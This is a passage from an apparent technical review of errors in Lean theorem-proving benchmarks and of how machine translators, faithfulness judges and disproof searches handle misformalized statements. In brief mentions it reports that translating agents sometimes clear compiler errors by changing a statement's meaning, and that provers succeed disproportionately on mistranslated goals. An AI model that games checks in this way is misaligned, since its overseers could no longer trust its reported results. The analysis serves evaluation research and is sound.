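| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 | 81 |

Together these are 185 statements, or 38% of the benchmark. Most of the errors made a problem easier, so no agent could use them for a disproof. The 16 unprovable statements are 3.3% of the benchmark.

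One of the 16 is an algebra problem about a real number r whose cube root satisfies ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. The solver has to show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is true. Cubing the first equation gives r + 1/r = 3³ − 3 · 3 = 18, and cubing again gives r³ + 1/r³ = 18³ − 3 · 18 = 5778. The original Lean version, with a shortened name, was:

```lean
theorem algebra_5778 (r : ℝ)
  (h₀ : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3) :
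  r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778 := sorry
```

The trouble comes from how Mathlib defines the power 1/3 for negative numbers. The usual cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib takes a complex cube root and keeps only its real part, which is half the cube root of the number's absolute value. In Lean, (−8) to the power 1/3 is therefore 1.

This lets a negative r satisfy the hypothesis. Let t = (3 + √5)/2, which solves t + 1/t = 3, and take r = −8t³, about −143.6. The cube root of 8t³ is 2t, and half of that is t, so Lean evaluates r to the power 1/3 as t and the hypothesis holds. But r³ + 1/r³ is negative, so it cannot be 5778. To repair the benchmark, Ospanov and colleagues wrote a Lean proof that a negative r gives a counterexample, which amounts to a spurious disproof.

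Their corrected version defines the school cube root explicitly. It adds the lines below after `(r : ℝ)`, writes `qpow r (1/3)` wherever `h₀` had `r ^ (1/3 : ℝ)`, and leaves the conclusion as it was:

```lean
  (qpow : ℝ → ℚ → ℝ)
  (hq : qpow = fun x q =>
    if 0 ≤ x then x.rpow (↑q) else -(-x).rpow (↑q))
```

Here `qpow` takes a real number x and a rational exponent q, and `rpow` is Mathlib's power function. For negative x, `qpow` removes the sign, takes the power and puts the sign back, so the cube root of −8 is −2 again. It would be wrong as a general power function, since it makes (−2)² equal to −4, but this theorem uses only the exponent 1/3. They also give a simpler repair, which is to add the hypothesis that r is not negative. Kimina-Prover failed on the original theorem and proved it after they corrected it.

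### When is a statement too simple?

The two "simplified" groups depend more on judgement. A clear case is a 2000 AMC problem that asks for the maximum of A·M·C + A·M + M·C + A·C, where A, M and C are nonnegative integers that add up to 12. The original Lean version states only that the expression is at most 112. An upper bound of 500 would also be true, so the statement does not establish that 112 is the maximum.

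Other cases are less convincing. A 1990 contest problem asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0,

which is 13. The original Lean version assumed that none of the three denominators is zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions because the contest text does not mention them and they make the proof easier. In ordinary arithmetic, however, the equation has no meaning when a denominator is zero, so the original version seems at least as faithful. The theorem remains true without the assumptions, but now the prover also has to rule out solutions that rely on Lean's rule that 1/0 = 0. No contestant had to do that.

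They classify another problem as "excessively simplified" although its original version looks equivalent to the text. The problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean version gives the points coordinates (a, b) and (c, d), assumes that both points lie on the curve and the line and that a ≠ c, and applies the distance formula. The new version defines the curve and the line as sets of points in the plane. Anyone who proves the original version has found the right distance, though there is a case for the label because a contest jury might want to see the step from geometry to coordinates.

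The audit produced two new versions of miniF2F. In miniF2F-v2s ("simplified"), the formal statement and the text match, and both include the answer. In miniF2F-v2c ("competition"), the IMO and AMC problems have their original contest wording. The solver has to find the answer if the contest did not give it, and multiple-choice problems include all the choices. In v2c, the AMC problem above becomes the statement that one of the five offered numbers is the greatest value of the expression.

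The new versions also contain errors. One v2c problem, as printed in the paper, asks for the value of a logarithmic expression. The choices in the text include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the choices in the Lean statement are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The right answer, 2, is on both lists, so the statement is provable and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their automatic checkers on both versions and certified eight defects in each, including three statements with counterexamples. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ospanov and colleagues that they supply a Lean proof for every problem, since no statement can have both a proof and a counterexample. Perhaps the two teams looked at different releases. The checkers certified 13 defects in an early Lean 4 port and none in the copy from the company Harmonic, but they look for mechanical faults such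 as unguarded divisions, so a copy with no certified defects can still misstate many problems.

### Scores when easier problems earn nothing

Ospanov and colleagues also measured how much the simplifications had inflated scores. One model translated each informal text into Lean, people kept the first translation that compiled and was faithful to the text, and a second model tried to prove it. The researchers then calculated a lenient score, which counts every proof that Lean accepts, and a strict score, which excludes proofs of excessively simplified versions of the contest problems.

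With Kimina's translator and the prover Goedel-V2, the results on the test problems were:

| Version | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| v2s | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| v2c | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original version of miniF2F, strict scoring lowers Goedel-V2's score by 28 points. Most of this drop probably comes from miniF2F's own simplified texts, since people had already screened the translations against the texts. On the corrected versions, the drop is 4 to 5 points.

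The abstract's summary figures combine different systems. Ospanov and colleagues write that the best accuracy rose from 40% on the original benchmark to 70% on the new version, but the 40% matches DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the original and the 70% matches Goedel-V2 on v2s. Goedel-V2 alone rose from 49.2% to 69.7%, or about 20 points instead of 30. The abstract also gives "about 36%" as the best result on the original, although the paper's table has higher ones, including the 49.2%. Ospanov and colleagues contrast the 36% with published accuracies of 97% for translators and 69% for provers, but the 97% came from an automated judge.

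In a separate test, the provers started from the formal statements. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 5 of the 13 test statements that had been unprovable, but it lost 7 proofs among the simplified statements and 10 among the excessively simplified ones. The errors had partly offset each other, so its overall score fell only from 73.4% to 68.1%, or about 13 problems. Weaker provers lost more. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL had proved 26 of the 36 excessively simplified validation problems, and after the corrections it proved 7.

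Ammanamanchi and colleagues saw both effects in other benchmarks. They corrected by hand 20 statements that had machine-certified defects and on which two provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where many statements had been too weak, the provers scored lower on the corrected versions.

### ProofNet

ProofNet, a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks, has the highest rate of false statements of any benchmark in these audits. *Ground False* (2026) examined 367 of its formal statements using Lean checks, a language model that judged faithfulness, and human review. It found that 104 (28%) were false and another 100 (27%) were unfaithful but not false, so 204 (56%) were flawed. A perfect prover could therefore solve at most 263 of the 367 (72%).

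The checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues had certified only five counterexamples in the original ProofNet. The two teams may have used slightly different copies, but that cannot explain the difference between 5 and 104. A checker that tries concrete numbers will find a failure at n = 0, but it will usually miss a false claim about objects such as infinite groups or metric spaces, because someone has to construct an entire structure as the counterexample.

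People who use Lean had known for some time that ProofNet was unreliable. In a November 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, the researcher Jason Rute suggested that the benchmark should have asked solvers to prove or disprove each statement. This would have made the false statements solvable and removed the 72% ceiling. But if disproofs had been rewarded in training, almost all of them would have refuted a faulty formalization rather than the original exercise, because textbook exercises that begin "Prove that" are nearly always true. In May 2025 Rute wrote that such errors appear "every time there is a new benchmark", naming miniF2F, ProofNet, CombiBench and ProverBench.

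*Ground False* also reports unfaithfulness rates from 4.8% to 60.0% for six other benchmarks, and attributes most of the difference to how carefully people curated each one. That seems plausible, since the audit used the same procedure throughout.

### Formal Conjectures and PutnamBench

An audit of 100 *Formal Conjectures* statements found 14 unfaithful, including 4 that were unprovable and 3 that were too weak. The audit combined corrections that contributors had already made with further checks by people and language models. The project calls the 14% a lower bound.

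The "solved" set of research conjectures was easier to formalize than its name might suggest, because only 50 of the 100 statements sampled are research results. The others are 34 sanity tests of definitions, 9 basic facts about new definitions, and 7 textbook results. Across the whole collection, 98% of the sanity tests and basic facts already have proofs, so few of them can be false. If all 14 unfaithful statements were research results, 28% of the research results in the sample would be unfaithful.

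The four unprovable statements limit the possible score to 96%, but this hardly matters yet because the best result that Moalla and colleagues report on this set is 78%. AlphaProof found no disproofs in ten runs over the set, so unprovable statements are not necessarily easy to disprove, even for an agent that is looking for them.

For PutnamBench, the evidence comes from provers instead of an audit. The benchmark has 672 problems from the Putnam, an annual contest for undergraduates. Moalla and colleagues tested h1, a program that lets a language model edit a Lean file, see the errors and keep trying until it succeeds or runs out of budget. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 problems, all except A5 from 2013 and A6 from 2021.

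PutnamBench's maintainers later corrected several statements, including the one for 2013 A5. Moalla and colleagues then made eight new attempts at each of the two problems, solving 2013 A5 seven times and 2021 A6 once. This suggests that the faulty statement had kept earlier attempts at 2013 A5 from succeeding, while 2021 A6 was simply hard. Two other systems, Aleph Prover and Humanfia, have also solved all 672 problems since the corrections.

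At most two of the 672 statements were unprovable when h1 first attempted them. The proofs do not show how many of the other 670 are weaker than the contest problems.

### Comparing the rates

The table puts these results together. A dash means that the source gives no separate figure.

| Benchmark | Source | Statements | Unfaithful | Unprovable | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, original | Ospanov and colleagues | 488 | about 40% | 16 (3.3%) | – |
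| miniF2F-v2s | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 488 | – | – | at least 3 (0.6%) |
| ProofNet | *Ground False* | 367 | 204 (56%) | – | 104 (28%) |
| ProofNet | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 371 | – | – | at least 5 (1.3%) |
| FormalMath | Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 5,560 | – | – | at least 55 (1.0%) |
| Six other benchmarks | *Ground False* | – | 4.8% to 60.0% | – | – |
| *Formal Conjectures*, "solved" sample | *Formal Conjectures* | 100 | at least 14 (14%) | 4 (4%) | – |
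| PutnamBench | Moalla and colleagues | 672 | – | at most 2 (0.3%) | – |

These numbers are not a reliable way to rank the benchmarks. The two rows for ProofNet cover nearly the same statements, yet one lists 20 times as many false statements as the other. The low figure for FormalMath comes from the same automatic checkers that missed most of the false statements in ProofNet, so FormalMath could easily contain hundreds more.

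The "unfaithful" column also mixes standards. Ospanov and colleagues count a statement as wrong if it gives the prover help that a contestant would not have had, even when it is logically equivalent to the text. Several of the errors they count in miniF2F therefore affect a problem's difficulty more than its meaning. In the *Formal Conjectures* sample, half of the unfaithful statements are problems at least as hard as the intended ones. A trainer might tolerate such statements when scoring a benchmark, but not when a proof is meant to settle a particular conjecture.

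The benchmarks had also been checked to different degrees when people examined them. Ospanov and colleagues used the original version of miniF2F, which lacks the many later repairs. The statements in *Formal Conjectures* had passed human review, and automated provers had been attempting to prove and disprove them. People had been correcting PutnamBench's statements for some time before h1 solved 670 of its problems. A low rate of false statements may therefore reflect years of use more than careful writing, and a new collection of training problems would not have that advantage.

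The share of disproofs that are spurious can't be calculated from the error rate alone, even if the error rate is accurate, because it also depends on how many goals are really impossible. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 statements are false only because they were misformalized. If all the goals are achievable, every disproof is spurious. If 300 of the other goals are impossible and their statements are faithful, an agent that disproves every false statement will produce 330 disproofs, of which 30, or 9%, are spurious. The share will be higher if the agent fails to disprove some of those 300 because they are harder to disprove than the misformalized statements.

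## How accurately machines translate goals and judge translations

A prover needs far more training statements than people can write. For AlphaProof, people wrote about 3,500. A language model produced about 80 million more by translating roughly 1 million problems from ordinary language, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

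In a typical pipeline, a language model writes several translations of each problem. Lean rejects those that do not compile, for example because they use a type `IrratNum` that Mathlib does not contain. A judge, usually another language model, then compares the remaining translations with the original text. A translation that fails either test can go back for repair with the error message or the judge's objection.

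Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, measured how much the first two steps help. GPT-4o, then a leading model, translated 31.0% of the ProofNet exercises correctly with one attempt at each. Sampling 50 translations per exercise, dropping those that did not compile and keeping the one most similar to the others raised this to 45.1%. Often the samples included a correct translation that the selection rule did not choose.

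AlphaProof's translator was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on problems with expert translations. Hubert and colleagues chose among its outputs by combining a majority vote, a compile check, translation back into English and quick attempts to prove or disprove each candidate. A panel of about three Lean experts then judged the results on 100 contest problems. The translator was right on 60% of the IMO problems and 64% of the Putnam problems. Its accuracy on the IMO problems was 81.3% in algebra but 33.3% in combinatorics.

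At those rates, around 30 million of the 80 million statements would be unfaithful, though this is a rough guess because the training problems may have been easier to translate. Hubert and colleagues kept the unfaithful statements on purpose, because a prover can practise on any well-formed statement. They also made about 80 translations per problem on average, so that at least one was likely to be right. This approach suits training a prover, but a disproof of one of these statements is weak evidence about the original problem.

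*Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's paper on its prover, describes a loop that translates a statement, judges it using signals from running it in Lean, and corrects it. A separate judge of faithfulness later compares formal proofs with informal ones. The loop is therefore good at repairing code that Lean rejects, but may not correct a wrong meaning. Harmonic uses a similar loop for the intermediate lemmas that the system generates while proving a theorem, and reports that some are still wrong after correction. A wrong lemma does little harm because the kernel still checks the proof of the main theorem.

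### Why compiling says little about meaning

To compile, a statement has to be grammatical, use names that exist, and give each operation the right kind of object. The false statement n − 1 + 1 = n meets all three conditions.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, compared how many translations compiled with how many were faithful, using 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both graded it at least 9 out of 10. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number that compiled and were rejected from 9 to 76.

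When the agent had its full set of tools, including a search of Mathlib, 87.2% of its translations compiled and 57.7% were accepted by the judges. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed 54 as errors. These errors likely occur because an agent can get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means. Acceptance was lower after long repairs, at 11.5% for translations that took 19 to 24 steps compared with 82.9% for those that took one or two. This must be partly because harder statements take longer.

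One of the confirmed errors would have allowed a spurious disproof. The textbook says that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, tacitly assuming that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib gives every matrix without an inverse the default inverse 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the Lean hypotheses but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so one of them missed the problem too.

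Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt per statement and no tools, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each. It accepted 21% of its own translations under the same conditions. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen these statements in training.

### Automated judges against people

In their audit of miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues compared an automated judge with Lean experts. They tested Kimina's translator and Herald, a translator trained on Mathlib statements with English descriptions. These are the shares of the original test problems that each evaluator counted as correctly translated:

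| Translator | Translations per problem | Automated judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

The judge looks far too lenient with 128 translations and too strict with one. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that it hallucinates more when the sampling budget is larger. A simpler explanation may be that the experts checked only the first translation that compiled, while the judge had up to 128 chances to find one it accepted. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad translations, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 bad translations is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. Its errors are surely not independent, but a pipeline that keeps sampling until the judge accepts a translation will still tend to find these errors.

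The bottom row shows the opposite error. The judge must have rejected good translations for at least 29.5% of the problems, which is the difference between Kimina's two scores.

This judge uses *back-translation*. One language model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original problem, and another compares the translation with the original English. The method fails when the first model reads Lean as ordinary mathematics. For example, it would probably translate n − 1 + 1 = n as "subtracting one from n and adding one gives n", which matches the goal but omits the truncated subtraction. The first model can also describe a correct statement badly, causing the judge to reject it.

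A judge that reads the Lean code directly can still miss the same errors. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports a hand check of 50 verdicts from a Claude Opus 4.5 judge. The judge missed six subtle errors, such as one predicate in place of another, and also flagged statements that were logically equivalent to the text. The sample came largely from troublesome cases, so six in 50 is not the judge's usual error rate.

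A judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. The judge's prompt in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) has a policy headed "NOT PICKY", which allows extra definitions if they are reasonable and leave the meaning unchanged. This helps keep the judge from rejecting unusual but correct translations, but anyone rewarding disproofs would probably want a stricter judge.

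On 59 translations by Aristotle, the two-judge rule of Zhang and colleagues agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times, and the reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations it accepted. These figures depend on Aristotle being a good translator. Six of the translations that compiled were unfaithful, and the judges caught four of them. One of the two misses is debatable because the reviewers disagreed about it. Six is too few to reliably estimate how often the judges miss unfaithful translations, but 96% of the translations a judge accepts can be faithful even when it misses a sizeable share of the unfaithful ones.

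### Proving that two translations agree

If a trusted Lean version of the problem already exists, a program can check the new translation against it by trying to prove that each implies the other, instead of relying on a judge's opinion.

Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif in 2024 to test such methods. Each of its 3,752 entries has an exercise in English, a reference statement in Lean, a machine translation and a human label for whether the translation is correct. Only 1,142 of the translations are labelled correct. Their best method, BEq+, uses a fixed set of Lean tactics to try to prove that a translation is equivalent to the reference. Of the translations it accepted, 98.0% were correct, but it accepted only 48.3% of the correct translations. The rest were also equivalent to the reference, but the tactics could not prove it.

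Stronger tools have not removed this limit. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to help them try to prove that paired translations of the same statement were equivalent. All the translations had been accepted, and they succeeded for 113 of 183 pairs. Of the 137 pairs that differed in more than superficial wording, they proved 67 equivalent, again about half.

Another problem is that a translation can be provably equivalent to a reference statement without meaning the same thing, since any two provable statements imply each other. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem are equivalent because anyone who can prove both can derive each without using the other. Poiroux and colleagues therefore let their main search tactic use only the other statement, not the whole library. To collect training examples for AlphaProof's translator, Hubert and colleagues had a low-compute version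 of AlphaProof prove that the generated and reference statements were equal. In Lean, any two true propositions are equal, so a prover could pass this test on an easy problem by proving both separately. The small computing budget should make this rarer on hard problems.

The reference may itself be wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements in ProofNet's Lean 4 versions (31.8%), fewer than the *Ground False* audit later found. And a trainer who already has a trusted formal statement doesn't need a new one. Equivalence proofs are therefore mostly useful for comparing translators, where missing many correct answers matters less.

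### Matching phrase by phrase

A single verdict on a whole statement does not show what the judge checked. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, ask a model to link each phrase of the text to the Lean code that expresses it and to mark each link as faithful or unfaithful. A condition with no counterpart is linked to nothing, and the whole statement counts as unfaithful if any link is unfaithful.

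The FaithAlign benchmark has 460 statements with the surrounding textbook material and relevant Lean definitions. Four experts spent about eight person-months marking 4,982 links. In one example, an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a vector space V. Earlier in the book, Axler lets the scalars be either real or complex, but ProofNet's Lean version covers only the complex case. Someone who reads only the exercise cannot tell that the real case is missing.

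GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects. Its overall verdicts had an accuracy of 93.1%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. When it missed a defect, it had usually not linked the relevant phrases at all. Its verdicts were often still right because one defect is enough to reject a statement. That is fine for a filter, but in a repair loop the translator would fix only the reported defect and return a statement that is still wrong.

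Feng and colleagues also withheld the textbook context and stated assumptions from 146 items. For 85 of these, reasonable readings of what remained led to opposite verdicts, so the correct answer was that the material was insufficient to decide. Astra gave that answer for 28.2% of them. When the researchers supplied the context for each reading, it judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. It apparently could judge either reading but usually chose one without detecting the ambiguity. If the source is ambiguous, as some of Erdős's problems are, such a judge could approve a Lean statement that formalizes a reading nobody intended.

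### Statements spread over a whole project

In research mathematics, the statement may be one line that hides everything of interest. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, discuss a theorem from OpenAI's collection of machine-checked results that reads, in essence:

```lean
theorem main : MainStatement
```

The theorem's meaning is in the definition of `MainStatement` and the definitions it depends on. The accompanying manuscript claims that a certain two-dimensional shape exists, but the Lean version does not require the shape to be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes. GPT-6 Astra had access to the whole project, but it focused on details of the proof and reported that the theorem matched the claim. This omission only weakens the theorem, but an omission that made the theorem refutable would be just as hard to spot.

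MechAlign uses a program to extract a theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, leaving out all proofs. A language model then compares the extracted material with the informal claim. In one example, the program kept 24 of 4,550 declarations. For definitions from Mathlib, it keeps only their names and types, so the reviewer would not see that the inverse of a non-invertible matrix is set to 0 by default.

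It is too early to say how much this helps. Shen and colleagues have assembled 501 review tasks from OpenAI's collection, a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a formal proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. The reference verdicts are provisional and come from models, and the planned comparison with ordinary reviewing is still to come.

### The errors that remain

Suppose a translator produces 1,000 statements, 200 of them wrong, and a judge catches 80% of the errors and passes every correct statement. The judge removes 160 wrong statements, leaving the trainer with 840, of which 40 (4.8%) are wrong.

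More generally, let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge passes, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. The share of wrong statements among those that pass is

em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

Keeping m at 20% and f at 0, the result depends heavily on the translator:

| Wrong before judging | Wrong after judging | Total that pass | Share wrong |
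|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 80 | 680 | 11.8% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 40 | 840 | 4.8% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 2 | 992 | 0.2% |

The top row has the error rate of AlphaProof's translator on IMO problems.

As translators improve, a larger share of the rejections from a judge with fixed error rates are mistaken. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a judge makes 10% errors in each direction, 79% of the translations it rejects are actually wrong when 30% of all translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% of all translations are wrong. Similarly, GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled from the newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a later review by stronger models classified only four as translation errors. The other 50 would have gone back for repairs they probably did not need, and each repair could introduce a new mistake. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2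 accepted, so the newer models' true error rate is unknown.

A second judge that also caught 80% of errors, independently of the first, would leave only 8 of the 40. But language models tend to overlook the same errors. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so requiring both to accept removed only 17.

The remaining errors also matter more than their number suggests, because a prover can succeed more often on mistranslated statements than on faithful ones. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate contest problems for a small prover, Gobble-Prover-4B. On MATH-500, a fairly easy set, the prover solved 46.0% of the statements, and automated checks flagged 9.6% of the solved ones as unfaithful. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, a much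 harder contest, it solved 9.3%, and the checks flagged 87.5% of those. Most of the faithful AIME statements were too hard for the prover, so the ones it solved were mostly mistranslations. Mistranslations can make up an even larger share of disproofs. If all 1,000 goals in the example are true, only the 40 mistranslated statements can be disproved.

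## How theorem provers search for disproofs and use them in training

Before a prover can look for a disproof, someone has to turn the original statement into one that contradicts it. Developers do this in two ways, only one of which always gives the true negation.

### Two ways to negate a statement

Most theorems have the form "for all x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H stands for the hypotheses and C for the conclusion. The negation is "some x satisfies H but not C", and such an x is a counterexample. Take the claim that every prime number is odd:

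```lean
theorem primes_odd (n : ℕ) (h : n.Prime) : Odd n := sorry
```

The number 2 refutes it:

```lean
theorem primes_odd_false : ∃ n : ℕ, n.Prime ∧ ¬ Odd n :=
  ⟨2, Nat.prime_two, by decide⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". The angle brackets hold the number 2, Mathlib's proof that 2 is prime, and a calculation showing that 2 is not odd. In Lean's classical logic, the ∃ statement is equivalent to the whole "for all" claim with `¬` in front, as in the subtraction example.

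The other method keeps the hypotheses in place and negates only the conclusion:

```lean
theorem primes_not_odd (n : ℕ) (h : n.Prime) : ¬ Odd n := sorry
```

This means that no prime is odd, which is false because 3 is an odd prime. A prover that could only try to prove `primes_odd` or `primes_not_odd` would fail at both, even though `primes_odd` has a one-line disproof.

Contradictory hypotheses cause the opposite problem:

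```lean
theorem five (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
theorem not_five (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : ¬ n = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is below 0, so both theorems are vacuously true and the same proof works for each. A trainer who accepted `not_five` as a disproof of `five` would reward a false disproof, because Lean also accepts `five`. The actual negation of `five`, "some natural number is below 0 and is not 5", has no proof.

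The two methods agree when exactly one object satisfies the hypotheses, as in many contest problems that ask for a value. If 2x + 3 = 11, then x must be 4, so showing that x is not 5 is the same as giving a counterexample to "x is 5". When several objects satisfy the hypotheses, a disproof is harder under the method that keeps the hypotheses, because the conclusion has to fail for all of these objects instead of just one.

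### Guessing and checking

To refute a claim about all x, a prover usually guesses a particular x and then proves that it is a counterexample. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two older tools that automate the guess: Nitpick, for the proof assistant Isabelle, and Plausible, for Lean. Such tools often use random testing, or solvers that look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. They work well for claims like the one about primes, where trying small numbers is enough.

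They are much less useful when the counterexample is a function or an infinite structure. A language model can draw on what it has read. For instance, to refute "every continuous function is differentiable", it can propose the absolute value function and then prove in Lean that this function is continuous but not differentiable at 0.

Developers use the resulting disproofs to remove false statements from a training set, to give a model examples to learn from, or to settle a task. How much a wrongly written statement matters depends on the use.

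### Removing false statements

The earliest of these uses was mainly to save computing time. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 mathematics problems in ordinary language and used a 7-billion-parameter model to translate them into Lean. At least 20% of the translations were incorrect even after a quality filter. A prover that tries to prove a false statement uses up its whole computing budget without finding a proof.

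Xin and colleagues filtered the statements for quality in two steps. First, the model graded each statement, and they dropped those it rated "fair" or "poor". Then the model replaced each conclusion with `False` and tried to prove the resulting statement. If it succeeded, the hypotheses contradicted each other and the original statement was vacuous, so they dropped it too. This left 712,073 statements. The model searched for a proof and a disproof of each one at the same time, and both searches stopped as soon as either succeeded.

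Xin and colleagues write the two targets as Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P. In the usual notation, Γ stands for the hypotheses and P for the conclusion, so this is the method that keeps the hypotheses. They say that a proof of one target conclusively shows that the other is unprovable, but this holds only if the hypotheses are consistent. Passing the `False` test makes consistency more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since the model may have missed a contradiction.

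One of the paper's examples shows what the method can miss. The problem is to prove that D² = 154, where D is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2), and a, b and c are nonzero. The model's translation assumed that a single number D is the determinant for *every* choice of a, b and c. But the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 when all three are 1, and 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1. The hypothesis is therefore contradictory, and the `False` test detected this.

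Xin and colleagues then suggest a corrected translation, which states that D² = 154 for any nonzero a, b and c. This version is no longer vacuous, but it is false, since a = b = c = 1 gives D = 13 and D² = 169. Their disproof search could not have removed it, because that search keeps the hypotheses and tries to prove that D² is never 154. That is also false, since b = c = 1 and a = 14 − √154 give D² = 154. Both the proof search and the disproof search would therefore run until they reached their limits. The example a = b = c = 1 would immediately prove the true negation, that D² ≠ 154 for some nonzero a, b and c.

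A spurious disproof is still useful for filtering, because the prover can't prove a false statement and the statement should be removed whether or not the original problem was sound. The filter doesn't catch translations that are too weak, because those are still true and so can't be disproved.

*DeepSeek-Prover* also trained on its disproofs instead of using them only as a filter. Xin and colleagues added every verified proof to the training data, including disproofs of statements that the model had mistranslated. A prover can still learn from these, as it can from AlphaProof's unfaithful statements. After several rounds of translating, proving and retraining, the researchers had 8 million statements with proofs, and the model had solved 52% of the miniF2F test problems, a strong result for 2024.

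### AlphaProof's settings

AlphaProof practised on about 80 million machine-written statements, many of them unfaithful. The published settings of Hubert and colleagues include those for the "matchmaker", the part of the system that assigned practice tasks. In the main training run, half of the attempts were attempts at a disproof. Each statement also had a weight that depended on what had happened to it so far:

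| Status of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 1.0 |
| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0.0 |

Statements with higher weights come up for practice more often. An undecided statement has 100 times the weight of a fully proved one, and a disproved statement does not come up again.

The system also searched for longer after each failure. It started with 250 simulations (steps in exploring possible proofs) and increased the number by 17% each time, up to 16,000. A statement would reach this limit after 27 failures. False statements that nobody removed would therefore have been among those that took the most computation.

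The 0.0 is a sampling weight that determines how often AlphaProof returns to a statement after disproving it, not the reward for a disproof. The settings list no reward value for proofs or disproofs, so they don't show whether AlphaProof was rewarded for its disproofs or used them only to discard false statements. In either case, a mistranslated statement could not keep producing disproofs, because AlphaProof stopped sampling it after the first one.

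### Training a model to find counterexamples

Li and colleagues set out to train disproving as a separate skill. They argue that provers are bad at it because little of their training data contains counterexamples. CounterMath, the only dataset they knew of that was made for this purpose, has 1,216 problems written in natural language.

They produced many more by removing hypotheses from theorems that already had proofs. Suppose a theorem has hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and conclusion C. A program deletes H₁, and the task is then to find an x that satisfies H₂ but not C. For example, a / b · b = a holds whenever b ≠ 0. Deleting that hypothesis recreates the false division statement from earlier, and a = 1 with b = 0 is a counterexample.

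Some of the resulting tasks are impossible. Before deleting a hypothesis to create a task, the program discards any that the original proof never used, but a proof can use a hypothesis that the theorem does not need. For example, a proof of (a + b) / c = a / c + b / c might use c ≠ 0, although in Lean the equation is true for every c. Deleting that hypothesis leaves a true statement, which has no counterexample.

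The theorems came from Mathlib, Lean Workbook, and the intermediate steps of machine-written proofs of miniF2F and PutnamBench problems. The program turned them into about 575,000 tasks, roughly 350,000 of which derived from PutnamBench.

For each task, Qwen3 8B proposed a counterexample in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, a successor of the 2024 prover, tried to turn it into a Lean proof. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the attempts that Lean accepted, and repeated the process with the next batch of tasks.

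If only full solutions count, the models learn nothing from tasks that are too hard for them. Li and colleagues therefore added a smaller reward for an easier target. Any counterexample must violate the deleted hypothesis H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. So the prover also tries to show that some x violates H₁, and the reward is

r = 0.8 · 1[main proof accepted] + 0.2 · 1[easier proof accepted]

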